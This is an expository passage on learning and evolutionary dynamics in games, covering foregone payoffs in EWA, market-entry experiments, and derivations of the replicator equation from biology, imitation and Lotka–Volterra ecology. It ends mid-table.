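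[x_1 (f_1 − f̄) + ε (x_2 f_2 − x_1 f_1)]/Q.

The second term moves probability from each action to the other in proportion to the payoff of the action it leaves. It raises a rare action's probability, much as the forgetting term does. With payoffs of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the learner settles at x_1 = 0.93. This spillover depends only on the chosen action's payoff, so the learner gets no information about the foregone one.

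Hopkins showed that if an equilibrium in which players randomise is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is also locally stable under the perturbed reinforcement rule. The working paper, Hopkins (2000), made the stronger claim that the two models have identical local stability at such equilibria, but the published abstract states only the one-way implication.

According to Hopkins, the main identifiable difference between the models is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster. This is because of the step sizes. After n rounds, the step is about β/n in fictitious play and 1/Q in reinforcement learning. Q grows by the payoff received in each round, so with an average payoff of 3, the reinforcement learning step is about 1/(3n), and fictitious play with β = 1 is about three times as fast. The comparison depends on β and on the payoffs, however, and Duffy and Hopkins note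 that the advantage from using foregone payoffs has been difficult to formalise.

Changing the payoffs would distinguish the two models more clearly. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same perturbation as above from a forgetful player who sometimes credits a payoff to the wrong action, and they warn that adding a constant to every payoff can change the outcome completely. With payoffs of 103 and 101 and ε = 0.05, the experimenting learner's final x_1 falls from 0.93 to 0.54. A player using stochastic fictitious play with β = 1 stays at 0.88, because only payoff differences affect its choices. Multiplying the original payoffs by ten leaves the experimenting learner at 0.93, but the fictitious player then takes the better action almost every time.

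## What people do with the payoffs they missed

Proportional learners who ignore foregone payoffs and Boltzmann learners who use them in full both move roughly as the replicator equation predicts, so experimenters can't identify which kind of learner a person is from choices that drift in that direction. To tell them apart, experimenters can show foregone payoffs to some participants and hide them from others, or estimate how strongly a missed payoff affects the next choice.

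### Half weight on what might have been

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, built a model that has the two theories as special cases. A learner using experience-weighted attraction, or EWA, keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into choices by a rule such as Boltzmann's. After a round the learner updates each score to

(φ N S_i + w_i × payoff of action i) / (ρN + 1),

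where w_i is 1 for the action taken and δ for every other action. N measures how much experience the learner has and becomes ρN + 1 after each round. The parameter φ fades old scores, and ρ fades old experience.

With δ = 0 and ρ = 0, only received payoffs count and the scores are cumulative. With δ = 1 and ρ = φ, the scores equal expected payoffs under the beliefs of weighted fictitious play. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2×2 games* (2017) also lists replicator dynamics among the rules that EWA generalises.

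Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, and their estimates of φ ranged from about 0.8, at which an old payoff loses half its weight in three rounds, to 1, at which it keeps its full weight. The two special cases, reinforcement and belief models, generally did worse than the full model, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reinforcement models often did better than belief models on the data used for fitting but worse on the data held back.

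For a Boltzmann learner with cumulative scores that do not fade (ρ = 0 and φ = 1), partial credit for foregone payoffs gives the mean dynamics

dS_i/dt = (δ + (1 − δ) x_i) f_i.

Inserting this into the equation for any Boltzmann learner gives

dx_i/dt = β x_i [δ (f_i − f̄) + (1 − δ)(x_i f_i − Σ_j x_j² f_j)].

The first part is the replicator equation and the second is the chosen-only equation, so δ is the replicator equation's weight in the mixture.

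With payoffs of 3 and 1, the log-odds of the better action change at the rate β[2δ + (1 − δ)(4x_1 − 1)]. Setting this to zero puts the lock-in threshold at

x_1 = 1/4 − δ/(2(1 − δ)).

The better action loses if its starting share x_1 is below a threshold, which falls to zero when δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, reaches 1/3. At Camerer and Ho's typical estimate of δ = 0.5, the better action wins from every start, but at x_1 = 0.2 its log-odds rise less than half as fast as with full feedback.

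To avoid drifting to the worse action wherever it starts, a learner needs a δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, at least as high as the ratio of the worse payoff to the better one. That ratio is close to 1 in many experiments. If one action always paid $8.20 and the other $8.00, a learner with δ = 0.5 would drift to the worse action if its initial probability of choosing the better one were below 0.48.

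### Who enters the market

Those two amounts come from an experiment by Duffy and Hopkins, who had groups of six students play the same market entry game for 100 rounds. A player who stayed out earned $8. A player who entered earned $8 + 2(2.1 − m), where m was the number of entrants, so two entrants earned $8.20 each and three earned $6.20 each. In a pure equilibrium two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium everyone enters with probability 0.22.

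The 54 students played in nine sessions, three under each of three conditions. In the first condition, players saw only their own payoff and did not know that they were in a game. In the second, they knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered, so they could work out foregone payoffs. For example, a player who stayed out while two others entered could calculate that entering as the third would have paid $6.20. In the third condition, players also saw who had entered.

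Duffy and Hopkins proved that proportional learners who see only their own payoffs eventually sort, with probability one, into players who always enter and players who always stay out. Boltzmann learners who know their foregone payoffs end up close to the same outcome if β is large enough. The mixed equilibria are saddle points, which attract play from some directions and repel it in others, so a group could stay near one for a long time before sorting. In both theories, knowing who entered doesn't affect how players learn.

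The table shows averages over the three sessions of each condition. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the entries were spread over the six players. It is 0 if all entered equally often and 0.667 if two players made all the entries.

| What players saw | Average payoff per round | Gini coefficient, last 10 rounds | Sessions fully sorted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | $7.82 | 0.62 | 0 of 3 |
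| Payoff rule and number of entrants | $7.60 | 0.50 | 0 of 3 |
| The same, and who entered | $7.75 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |

Knowing foregone payoffs did not by itself speed up sorting. Players who could calculate them entered too often and earned less over the 100 rounds than players who knew almost nothing. Showing players the names did speed up sorting. Of the three groups that saw them, one stayed sorted from round 54 and another from round 85, while the third held a sorted pattern only from round 63 to round 69.

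In the first of these groups, three players competed for the two profitable places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 during rounds 31 to 40. One of them eventually gave up. Duffy and Hopkins considered whether some players deliberately kept entering to teach the others to stay out, but found only this one clear case.

The students used foregone payoffs when they could work them out. Duffy and Hopkins related each decision to how much more than $8 the player had earned on average by entering, and to how much more than $8 the player would have earned on average by entering in the rounds spent outside. For players who saw only their own payoffs, an extra dollar in the first average roughly doubled the odds of entering. For players who could work out foregone payoffs, the first average had no significant effect, but an extra dollar in the second raised the odds by about 26 per cent, or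 by about 85 per cent if they also saw who had entered.

Those players look closer to belief learners than to Camerer and Ho's typical participant. But a δ of 1 gives foregone payoffs the same weight as received ones, and these estimates give them more. The experiment had only three groups per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Players in the second condition used foregone payoffs without sorting any faster, so using this information did not always speed up sorting.

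### Seeing the loss that someone else would have taken

Foregone payoffs have a clearer effect on how much risk people take. To see why, suppose a learner chooses between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 in 95 per cent of rounds and −20 in the rest, an average loss of 0.05 per round. The learner keeps a running average of each option's payoffs, moves it a fifth of the way toward each new payoff, and always takes the option with the higher average. It starts out preferring the risky option.

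With chosen-only feedback, the first loss makes the learner switch permanently to the safe option. The risky option's score can be at most 1 before the loss, so it falls to −3.2 or lower, and the learner never receives the payoffs that would bring it back up.

With full feedback, the learner still sees the risky option's payoffs while choosing the safe one. After about seven rounds without another loss, the risky option's score is above zero again and the learner returns to it. In the long run it takes the risky option about two thirds of the time, though it would earn more by never taking it. The extra information leads this learner to take more risks and earn slightly less.

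*Disentangling the Effects of Counterfactual Feedback on Maximization and Risk Preference* varied whether participants saw the outcome of the option they had rejected and, separately, whether the risky or the safe option had the higher expected value. Seeing the rejected option's outcome changed participants' willingness to take risks more than it changed their success in choosing the better option.

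People who learn about options by trying them tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. One explanation is that they have seen too few of these outcomes. According to *Description- versus experience-based choice*, this cannot fully explain the tendency in experiments with many rounds and feedback on rejected options, because participants do see the rare event. The conflict between exploring and earning cannot explain it there either, because participants can learn about an option without choosing it. Giving recent outcomes more weight, as the learner above does, would produce this tendency with feedback on every option.

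Sometimes people can choose whether to find out what they missed. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, participants decided how many pumps to make in a gambling task, and after banking their winnings they could ask how much more they might have won. They felt worse when they looked, with an average mood rating of −0.42, compared with 0.47 when they did not. The more they found they had missed, the more pumps they made next time (p = 0.02). A positive δ implies the same response, because the payoff of the bolder action raises its score even though the player did not take it. However, participants chose when to look, so the difference in mood may partly reflect when they were curious.

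### Payoffs that stay hidden

A learner who cannot see a foregone payoff still needs a rule for scoring the action it did not take. If scores are cumulative, leaving that score unchanged is the same as assuming a payoff of zero, and assuming any other fixed payoff has the same effect as shifting all the payoffs by a constant.

A learner could also guess from memory, assuming that an untaken action would have given the same payoff as the last time it was taken. If payoffs are fixed, this guess is right once the learner has tried each action, and from then on the learner behaves as if it had full feedback. In a game, the guess goes out of date when the opponents change their behavior, and the learner finds out only by trying the action again.

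Some people may instead let the value of an untaken option fade. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas that account for people's choices. The search started from a standard learning model with one learning rate for outcomes better than expected and another for worse ones. It replaced these with a single rate and made the values of unchosen options decay, at a speed that varies between people in the new model.

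If the values fade towards zero, decay is also a guess. Moving a score a tenth of the way to zero is the same as updating an averaged score with a payoff of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. This guess can trap a learner that would otherwise escape. When the decay rate equals the learning rate α, the mean dynamics are

dS_i/dt = α (x_i f_i − S_i).

With payoffs of 3 and 1, the choice probabilities stop changing where ln(x_1/x_2) = β(4x_1 − 1). When the sensitivity β is below about 3.6, this equation has one solution, at which the learner mostly takes the better action. When β = 4, it has three, and a learner that starts out taking the better action less than 13 per cent of the time ends up taking it about 3 per cent of the time. Without decay, Q-learning with the same payoffs has a single resting point for any β.

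Experimenters can test the decay model's prediction that, when the best option changes, people will be slower to switch to the new one the longer they have left it unchosen. With a decay rate of 0.1 per round, an option once valued at 1 is valued at 0.35 after 10 rounds without a choice and 0.04 after 30. A model with two learning rates and no decay keeps the value at 1.

### What a good fit can hide

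Critics have long objected that EWA has so many parameters that it could fit almost anything. Camerer and Ho partly answered this by testing the model on held-back data, since a model that had only fitted noise should predict new choices badly. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong reduced the model to one parameter by fixing some of the others at plausible values and replacing the rest with functions of the player's experience, so that the weights adjust during play.

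A second objection is that a single δ fitted to all participants may not describe any of them. If half credit only the payoffs they receive and the other half credit all payoffs equally, an untaken action gets half credit on average, and the fitted δ may come out near 0.5 although it is wrong for each person. Nyarko and Schotter, in *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, therefore compared models person by person. Their participants played a constant-sum game with two actions each for 60 rounds. Before each choice, they stated what they expected the opponent to do and were paid more for accurate forecasts.

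Shachat and Swarthout (2008) found in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* that a Boltzmann rule using players' stated beliefs predicted choices better than EWA or the reinforcement model of Erev and Roth. The beliefs jumped wildly from one round to the next, unlike the slow-moving averages of fictitious play. So people may take foregone payoffs into account without following the rule that economists fit to them.

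Shachat and Swarthout tested fitted rules by having people play against them. They estimated EWA and the Erev–Roth model from games between pairs of people, then programmed computers to play by the fitted models. New participants played each other for 23 rounds, after which a computer secretly replaced each person's opponent.

The programs detected when a person departed from equilibrium, often more reliably than people do, and moved towards the best reply, but too little to profit. No program earned significantly more than a person in the same role in any of six comparisons, and in two a program earned significantly less. Against a participant who chose the safe action in every round, the reinforcement program gave the best reply only about 70 per cent of the time. Shachat and Swarthout contrast this with earlier experiments, in which people detected an opponent's non-optimal mix of actions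 only if it was far enough from optimal, but then moved decisively towards the best reply.

In simulations, the models had reproduced the average choices of the human pairs, and their weak responses showed up only in games against people. Shachat and Swarthout could not fit EWA to one of the two games. In two of the pairs, one player kept choosing the safe action while the other kept gambling. EWA gave the safe choices a probability near zero whatever its parameters, so the standard estimation method failed.

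Regressions can mislead in a similar way. In the Duffy and Hopkins experiment, players who saw only their own payoffs also seemed to respond to foregone payoffs, which they could not have known. The effect was statistically significant but in the wrong direction. Duffy and Hopkins attribute it to an arithmetic link between the two averages in the regression.

Psychologists have fitted Q-learning to people's choices between two options that each either pay or don't, with feedback on both. The fits suggest that people learn more from good news than from bad news about the option they chose, and the reverse for the option they rejected. The first pattern alone is called positivity bias, and the two together are called confirmation bias. A 2025 reanalysis, *Bias or Optimality?*, raises doubt about whether people have these biases. It fitted the same model to an artificial agent that used Bayes'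 rule and had neither bias, and the fit showed both.

The size of the agent's updates helps to explain this. Suppose a Bayesian starts with no opinion about an option's chance of paying. After n results, the next one moves the estimate 1/(n + 3) of the way towards 1 if the option paid or 0 if it didn't. This fraction is the same for good and bad news, and for chosen and unchosen options. It falls from a third for the first result to 1/23 for the twenty-first. A model with constant learning rates cannot make later results count for less. Discounting bad news about a favoured option affects choices similarly, because both make a learner slow to abandon that option.

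The outcomes participants are shown can change which model best fits their choices. In one pair of tasks in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, participants learned about two options that paid with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and two others that paid with probabilities 0.76 and 0.56. In one version they also saw foregone outcomes for the 0.76 option during the early rounds, which led them to repeat that option less often. A model in which people tend to repeat past actions fitted this version best. With the same payoff probabilities but no early foregone outcomes, a model in which people judge each option relative to its alternative fitted best.

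## The same equation in evolution, imitation and ecology

Members of a population do not need to know their foregone payoffs. Different members use different strategies at the same time, so every strategy earns its payoff and no one has to estimate what the alternatives would have earned. The mix of strategies can change through reproduction or copying, even if no member learns.

### Growth

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, assume that each individual uses one strategy all its life and passes it on to its offspring. They take the payoff f_i to be the growth rate of strategy i, that is, births minus deaths per user and unit of time. If n_i individuals use strategy i, then

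dn_i/dt = n_i f_i.

The whole population, N = Σ n_i, changes at the rate Σ n_i f_i = N f̄. The share of strategy i is x_i = n_i/N, and a quotient grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. The share therefore grows at f_i − f̄ per unit of share, which gives

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

If 20 individuals use a strategy with payoff 3, 80 use one with payoff 1, and each group grows exponentially at a rate equal to its payoff, then after one unit of time the groups number 20e³ ≈ 402 and 80e ≈ 217. The better strategy's share has risen from 0.2 to 0.65. A full-feedback Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that starts out choosing the better strategy with probability 0.2 also reaches 0.65 in that time.

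The factor x_i arises because a strategy with more users has more parents. It is the same as the sampling factor of the chosen-only learner, since a strategy earns payoffs only where somebody uses it. The counts n_i behave like the scores of a learner who chooses in proportion to accumulated payoffs, because each use of a strategy adds to its count and its share is its count divided by the total. The logarithms of the counts behave like the scores of a full-feedback Boltzmann learner, because ln n_i rises at the rate f_i however rare the strategy is. These are two different ways for a single learner to reach the replicator equation, but in a growing population they are the same process written in two sets of variables.

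Raising everyone's death rate equally does not change the population shares. If we subtract 4 from both payoffs, the population shrinks to about 7.4 and 4.0 individuals after one unit of time, but the share is again 0.65. By contrast, subtracting a constant changes where a chosen-only Boltzmann learner ends up.

### Imitation

Strategies can also spread among members who never reproduce. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, describe a rule they credit to Helbing. From time to time, a member compares its payoff with that of another member picked at random. If the other earns more, the member adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise it keeps its own.

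Consider two strategies i and j. A user of j who reconsiders meets a user of i with probability x_i, so the flow from j to i is x_j x_i (f_i − f_j) when i pays more, and zero otherwise. The flow from i to j is x_i x_j (f_j − f_i) when j pays more, and zero otherwise. Only one of the two is ever running, and in both cases the net flow into i is x_i x_j (f_i − f_j). Adding up over all j gives

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (f_i − f_j) = x_i (f_i − f̄).

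In the running example, the probability that a reconsidering member uses the poor strategy and meets a user of the good one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Multiplying this by the payoff difference of 2 gives 0.32, the usual rate at x_1 = 0.2.

Here x_i is the chance of finding someone to copy. The rule uses a foregone payoff, but the member doesn't have to sample it because someone else already has, as when a commuter asks a colleague about the side road. The imitator must be able to earn the same payoff, which is true when members are interchangeable but not when, say, the colleague owns a faster car.

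Suppose instead that members never see anyone else's payoff. Each becomes dissatisfied at the rate c − f_i, where c is a constant at least as large as any payoff, and then copies a random member, whatever that member earns. The net flow from j to i is x_i x_j [(c − f_j) − (c − f_i)], which is x_i x_j (f_i − f_j) as before. With c = 4, users of the poor strategy reconsider three times as often as users of the good one. The flows are 0.8 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.48 towards the good strategy and 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16 away from it, a difference of 0.32 again. So a population follows the replicator equation without any correction even when its members see only their own payoffs and what others do.

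The result depends on the linear response to payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider members who always switch when the person they compare themselves with earns more, however small the difference. A strategy then gains share when it pays more than the median payoff in the population, instead of the mean. They also report that for essentially every non-linear function of the payoff difference, if the net flow between strategies i and j is x_i x_j times that function, strictly dominated strategies can survive in some games.

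### Hawks, doves and evolutionary stability

Biologists use the replicator equation mainly to find out which mixtures of behaviour can last. *Disc Game Dynamics* lists sex ratios, ritual fighting, mate choice, sibling rivalry and the virulence of infections among the applications. The classic example is the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to describe conflicts between animals. Hawks fight over a resource, and doves back down when they meet a hawk. Roca and colleagues use these payoffs:

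| An animal's strategy | Payoff against a dove | Payoff against a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3 | 1 |
| Hawk | 5 | 0 |

The best thing to do is the opposite of what the other animal does. If a share x of the population are doves, a dove earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average and a hawk earns 5x. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x).

The share of doves, x, rises when it is below one third and falls when it is above. At x = 0.1 a dove earns 1.2 and a hawk 0.5, and x rises at a rate of 0.063. At x = 0.9 a dove earns 2.8 and a hawk 4.5, and x falls at a rate of 0.153. From any mixed start the population ends up with one third doves, and small deviations from that state halve in about one unit of time. Everyone then earns 5/3. In a population of only doves everyone would earn 3, but a single hawk would earn 5 and its descendants would spread.

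Maynard Smith and Price's test for such states needs no equation of motion. A state p is evolutionarily stable if any small group that switches to a different mix earns less, on average, than the rest of the population. This amounts to two conditions. First, no mix earns more against p than p does, so p is a Nash equilibrium. Second, if another mix q earns as much against p as p does, then q earns less against q than p does.

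With one third doves, both strategies earn 5/3, so every mix ties and the second condition decides. Let q contain a share y of doves. Against q, the state p earns (1 + 2y)/3 + (2/3)(5y) = 1/3 + 4y, while q earns y(1 + 2y) + (1 − y)5y = 6y − 3y². The difference is

1/3 − 2y + 3y² = 3(y − 1/3)²,

which is positive for every y other than 1/3, so p passes. The same expression has a dynamic meaning. When the population's actual share of doves is y, it is the rate at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the population shrinks. In Matching Pennies that rate was zero and the players circled forever.

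Two learners who play the hawk–dove game against each other behave differently from a single population, because each has its own probability of playing dove. If these probabilities are x and y, then dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x). If x and y start exactly equal, both go to one third, but any difference between them grows. From x = 0.4 and y = 0.3, the first learner ends up always playing dove and earning 1, and the second always playing hawk and earning 5.

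Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from borderline cases, an evolutionarily stable state attracts nearby solutions of the replicator equation. The converse also holds for two strategies, but they gave an example with three where it fails.

| Payoff to | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three strategies earn the same when their shares are in the proportions 15 : 11 : 9. Suppose a small group enters that uses strategies 1 and 2 in the proportion 18 : 17. The group earns as much as the residents against the resident mix, but it earns 2.26 against its own mix while the residents earn 2.24, so the state is not evolutionarily stable. However, strategy 2 earns 3.06 against the group's mix and strategy 1 only 1.51, so users of strategy 2 multiply, the group's proportions change, and the population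 spirals back to where it was. The group could keep its advantage only if its members shared their earnings. Taylor and Jonker conclude that stability under the dynamics is the right notion where such transfers are impossible, though they expected biologists to keep using the simpler test of evolutionary stability.

### Species as strategies

Ecologists describe interacting species with the Lotka–Volterra equations. If y_i is the abundance of species i, then

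dy_i/dt = y_i (r_i + Σ_j c_ij y_j),

where r_i is the growth rate of species i when everything is rare and c_ij is the effect that each unit of species j has on it. Abundances can grow without limit, while shares must add up to one, so the equations look quite different from the replicator equation. Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that they are equivalent: n species correspond to n + 1 strategies.

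The extra strategy supplies the missing number. Add to the n species a fictitious one whose abundance is always 1, and let T = 1 + Σ y_j be the new total. (In *The gradient flow of the polarization measure. With an appendix* (2015), this is "a constant population of one individual".) Define the shares

x_i = y_i/T for the real species, and x_0 = 1/T for the fictitious one.

Now define a game. Strategy i earns c_ij against strategy j and r_i against strategy 0, and strategy 0 earns nothing against anybody. The payoff of strategy i is then

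f_i = r_i x_0 + Σ_j c_ij x_j = x_0 (r_i + Σ_j c_ij y_j),

because x_j = x_0 y_j. Write g_i for the bracket, which is the growth rate of species i, so that g_i = f_i/x_0. The fictitious species has growth rate zero and payoff zero, so the same relation holds for it.

By the quotient rule, each share grows at the growth rate of its species minus the average growth rate, exactly as in the derivation from births and deaths:

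dx_i/dt = x_i (g_i − Σ_j x_j g_j) = x_i (f_i − f̄)/x_0.

Only the factor 1/x_0 = T separates this from the replicator equation. It is the same for every strategy, so it changes how fast the system moves along its path and leaves the path itself alone. Measuring time by a clock that runs T times as fast, dτ = T dt, removes it:

dx_i/dτ = x_i (f_i − f̄).

The converse, which holds for any replicator equation, takes one more step: choosing a strategy that is present and subtracting its row of payoffs from every row. This adds a constant to each column, which leaves the dynamics unchanged, and gives the chosen strategy, labelled 0, zero payoffs. Then r_i and c_ij can be read off the payoff table, and the abundances are y_i = x_i/x_0. These are the odds of strategy i against strategy 0, so for a full-feedback Boltzmann learner they equal exp(β(S_i − S_0)). The learner's odds therefore rise and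 fall like the populations of species that compete, cooperate or prey on one another.

Logistic growth is the simplest check. A single species with dy/dt = y(1 − y) grows until it reaches its carrying capacity of 1. Here r = 1 and c = −1, so strategy 1 earns −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x and strategy 0 earns nothing. The replicator equation is dx/dτ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), which comes to rest at x = 1/2. This matches the carrying capacity, since y = 1 gives x = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The speeds also agree. For example, at y = 0.25, x = 0.2 and dy/dt = 0.1875, so dx/dt = 0.1875/1.25² = 0.12. The replicator equation gives dx/dτ = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, and multiplying by T = 1.25 gives 0.12.

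In the hawk–dove game, the number of doves per hawk, y, follows the logistic equation once time is rescaled. With hawks as strategy 0, r = 1 − 0 = 1 and c = 3 − 5 = −2, so dy/dτ = y(1 − 2y). The ratio levels off at half a dove per hawk, which makes one third of the population doves.

### What carries over and what does not

The replicator and Lotka–Volterra equations have the same paths, so results about the paths of one apply to the other. In their three-strategy example, Taylor and Jonker replaced the payoff of 1 that strategy 2 earns against itself with a variable. The mixed state is stable as long as this payoff is below 3, and they argued that just above 3 the population must approach a stable limit cycle. But Hofbauer later proved that the replicator equation with three strategies has no limit cycles, and neither do the Lotka–Volterra equations for two species. Hofbauer and Sigmund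 report both periodic and chaotic attractors for four strategies, which correspond to three species.

Evolutionary stability does not always carry over. *Exclusion and multiplicity for stable communities in Lotka-Volterra systems* (2021) points out that a rescaling can destroy evolutionary stability while leaving the Lotka–Volterra equilibria intact. A change of units is enough. Suppose two species do not interact and grow logistically, one at rate 1 and the other at rate 9, each to a carrying capacity of 1. The corresponding game has an evolutionarily stable mixed state with shares of one third each. If we now count in units half as large, both capacities become 2 and the shares become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This new state is not evolutionarily stable, even though the species behave exactly as before.

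Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, use the equivalence to ask which communities can coexist stably. They fix only the signs of the growth rates and interactions (who competes with, eats or helps whom) and check whether some choice of their sizes allows all species to coexist stably. Obligate mutualists, which help each other and die out alone, can never do so. For example, two species that follow dy_1/dt = y_1(−1 − y_1 + 2y_2), and the same equation with the labels swapped, stay constant when both abundances are 1. If both fall slightly below 1, they decline to zero, and if both rise slightly above 1, they grow without limit.

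Çelik and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of obligate mutualists. They also prove that stable coexistence is impossible in eleven four-species networks, as an earlier numerical search had suggested. Each such network corresponds to a range of two-player games in which no mixture of all the strategies is evolutionarily stable.

These impossibility results depend on species affecting each other only in pairs. If a species' growth can also depend on products of the abundances of others, stable coexistence is always possible for some choice of the added terms, whatever the pairwise effects. Çelik and colleagues give an example with four obligate mutualists whose growth is limited when several partners are abundant together. In the corresponding game, individuals meet in groups of three or more, so payoffs are no longer averages over single opponents.

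### Competing strains

Epidemiologists have derived the replicator equation from models of infection. In one model, hosts recover, can catch the disease again, and can carry two strains at once. If the strains are similar, their shares obey a replicator equation in which the payoff of strain i against strain j is the invasion fitness of i against j. This is the rate at which a few cases of i would initially spread where j is established. A strain's invasion fitness against itself is zero.

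*Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where each strain has the same invasion fitness λ_i against every other strain. A strain gains nothing when it meets itself, so its payoff is λ_i (1 − x_i), where x_i is its share. At equilibrium all surviving strains have the same payoff Q, so x_i = 1 − Q/λ_i, and a strain with λ_i below Q cannot survive. Because the shares add up to one, Q = (k − 1)/Σ(1/λ_i) when k strains survive, with the sum taken over those strains.

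With fitnesses of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, we can find the survivors by adding strains from fittest to least fit. The first two give Q = 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the third strain also survives. The three together give Q = 0.47, which is above 0.2, so the fourth dies out. The survivors' shares are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06. If all the fitnesses are positive, the population reaches this state from any start in which every strain is present.

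Coexistence is limited even in this favourable case. When the fitnesses are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average number of survivors from a pool of N strains is about √(2N). A pool of 50 leaves about 10 survivors, and a pool of 200 leaves about 20. A newcomer may join the survivors, fail to establish itself, or drive out some of the weaker ones, and Le and colleagues give the exact range of λ for each outcome.

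Le and colleagues tested the model on *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that lives in the nose and throat and comes in many variants called serotypes. Some choice of the λ_i fits the shares in any single country perfectly, so a test needs several countries. If each serotype has the same λ_i everywhere, then 1 − x_i in one country should be a fixed multiple of 1 − x_i in another. They compared Denmark, Iran, Brazil, Nepal and Mozambique, which had seven serotypes in common, and did not find clear support for this. The test also assumes that every country had reached its steady state. The result counts against the version with one number per strain, but it doesn't rule out the replicator equation with a full table of invasion fitnesses.

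### Where the assumptions bite

Roca and colleagues focus on two of the replicator equation's assumptions, that individuals meet at random and that payoffs equal their averages. Departures from these assumptions can have drastic consequences.

The replicator equation uses average payoffs, which require many encounters between births. Suppose cooperating pays 4 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting pays 3 and 1. Cooperating pays more against either opponent, so it takes over under the replicator equation. Now suppose only one random pair plays before each birth, and one of the two becomes the parent with probability proportional to its payoff. In a mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 2, so the defector is the parent 60 per cent of the time. If half the population cooperates, a newborn is a cooperator with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and cooperation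 declines. If everyone had met everyone before the birth, cooperators would have averaged 3 and defectors 2, and 60 per cent of newborns would be cooperators. Roca and colleagues find the same reversal in games of this kind when the population renews itself quickly. Batch learners face a similar problem when their batches are too short.

A finite population of hawks and doves stays near one third doves for a while, but chance eventually removes one of the two types, and without mutation it never comes back. Roca and colleagues cite work in which states that are evolutionarily stable in an infinite population are no longer stable in a small one. In conflicts where the two sides have different roles, a small population can even evolve in the opposite direction from an infinite one.

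Mutation is easier to include in the replicator equation. Adding a small constant inflow of every strategy keeps them all present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an inflow of 0.01 per unit of time holds cooperators at about 1 per cent, when they would otherwise vanish.

The assumption that individuals meet at random fails wherever they mostly meet their neighbours. In a well-mixed population, where meetings are random, two species coexist if each can invade the other. In the hawk–dove game, for example, rare doves earn 1 more than the hawks around them, and rare hawks earn 2 more than the doves around them, so the share of doves settles at 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If only one species can invade, it takes over. If neither can, the one that starts out common enough takes over.

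In *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026) let the invasion fitnesses vary from place to place while the species spread by diffusion and drift. If the fitnesses are the same everywhere, movement makes no difference to the first two outcomes. If they vary, each species has an overall invasion rate for the whole region, but Freire and colleagues prove that the signs of the two rates no longer always decide the result. Both species can persist in a stable mixture even when one has a negative invasion rate. That species would fail if it arrived in small numbers, but it can persist if it is already common enough.

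## Where the round-by-round process departs from its limit

Every derivation so far has replaced a round-by-round process with a smooth curve. Full-feedback Boltzmann learners, Cross learners and populations of imitators all follow the replicator equation in the limit of small steps. But this limit holds only over a fixed stretch of time, so it doesn't guarantee that the process stays near the curve in the long run.

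### What the approximation theorems promise

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove a bound on this departure for finite populations. In a population of N members, one randomly chosen member reconsiders its strategy every 1/N units of time, so each switch changes a strategy's share by 1/N. For any fixed time span and tolerance, the probability that any share strays from the differential equation's solution by more than the tolerance during that span falls exponentially as N grows. Doubling the population squares the exponential factor in their bound, so a factor of 1 in 100 for 1,000 members becomes 1 in 10,000 for 2,000.

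The theorem fixes the time span and then makes the population large. The outcome can differ if we instead fix the population and let time run on. Imitators never switch to a strategy that nobody uses, and Benaïm and Weibull point out that a finite population of them ends up using a single strategy with probability one. In the hawk-dove game, for example, the population ends up all hawks or all doves, although the replicator equation keeps the share of doves at one third forever.

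The two results are compatible because, as Benaïm and Weibull show, the population stays near a state that attracts solutions of the replicator equation for a time that grows exponentially with N. The population can then leave for good, which they call metastability. They consider this departure of little practical relevance when the population is large. For a single learner, the step size takes the place of 1/N, and it is often not small.

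### Large steps without any noise

The round-by-round process can depart from its limit even without randomness. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three deterministic processes, all with the replicator equation as their limit, in a game with two actions, A and B. Players who choose the same action earn nothing. Otherwise A earns γ_A and B earns γ_B, so each action earns the most when few others choose it. With payoffs scaled so that γ_A + γ_B = 1, the replicator equation takes the share x of A to p = γ_A from any mixed start.

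With a step of δ, the three processes update x as follows.

| Process | Next value of x | Factor multiplying a small deviation from p |
|---|---|---|
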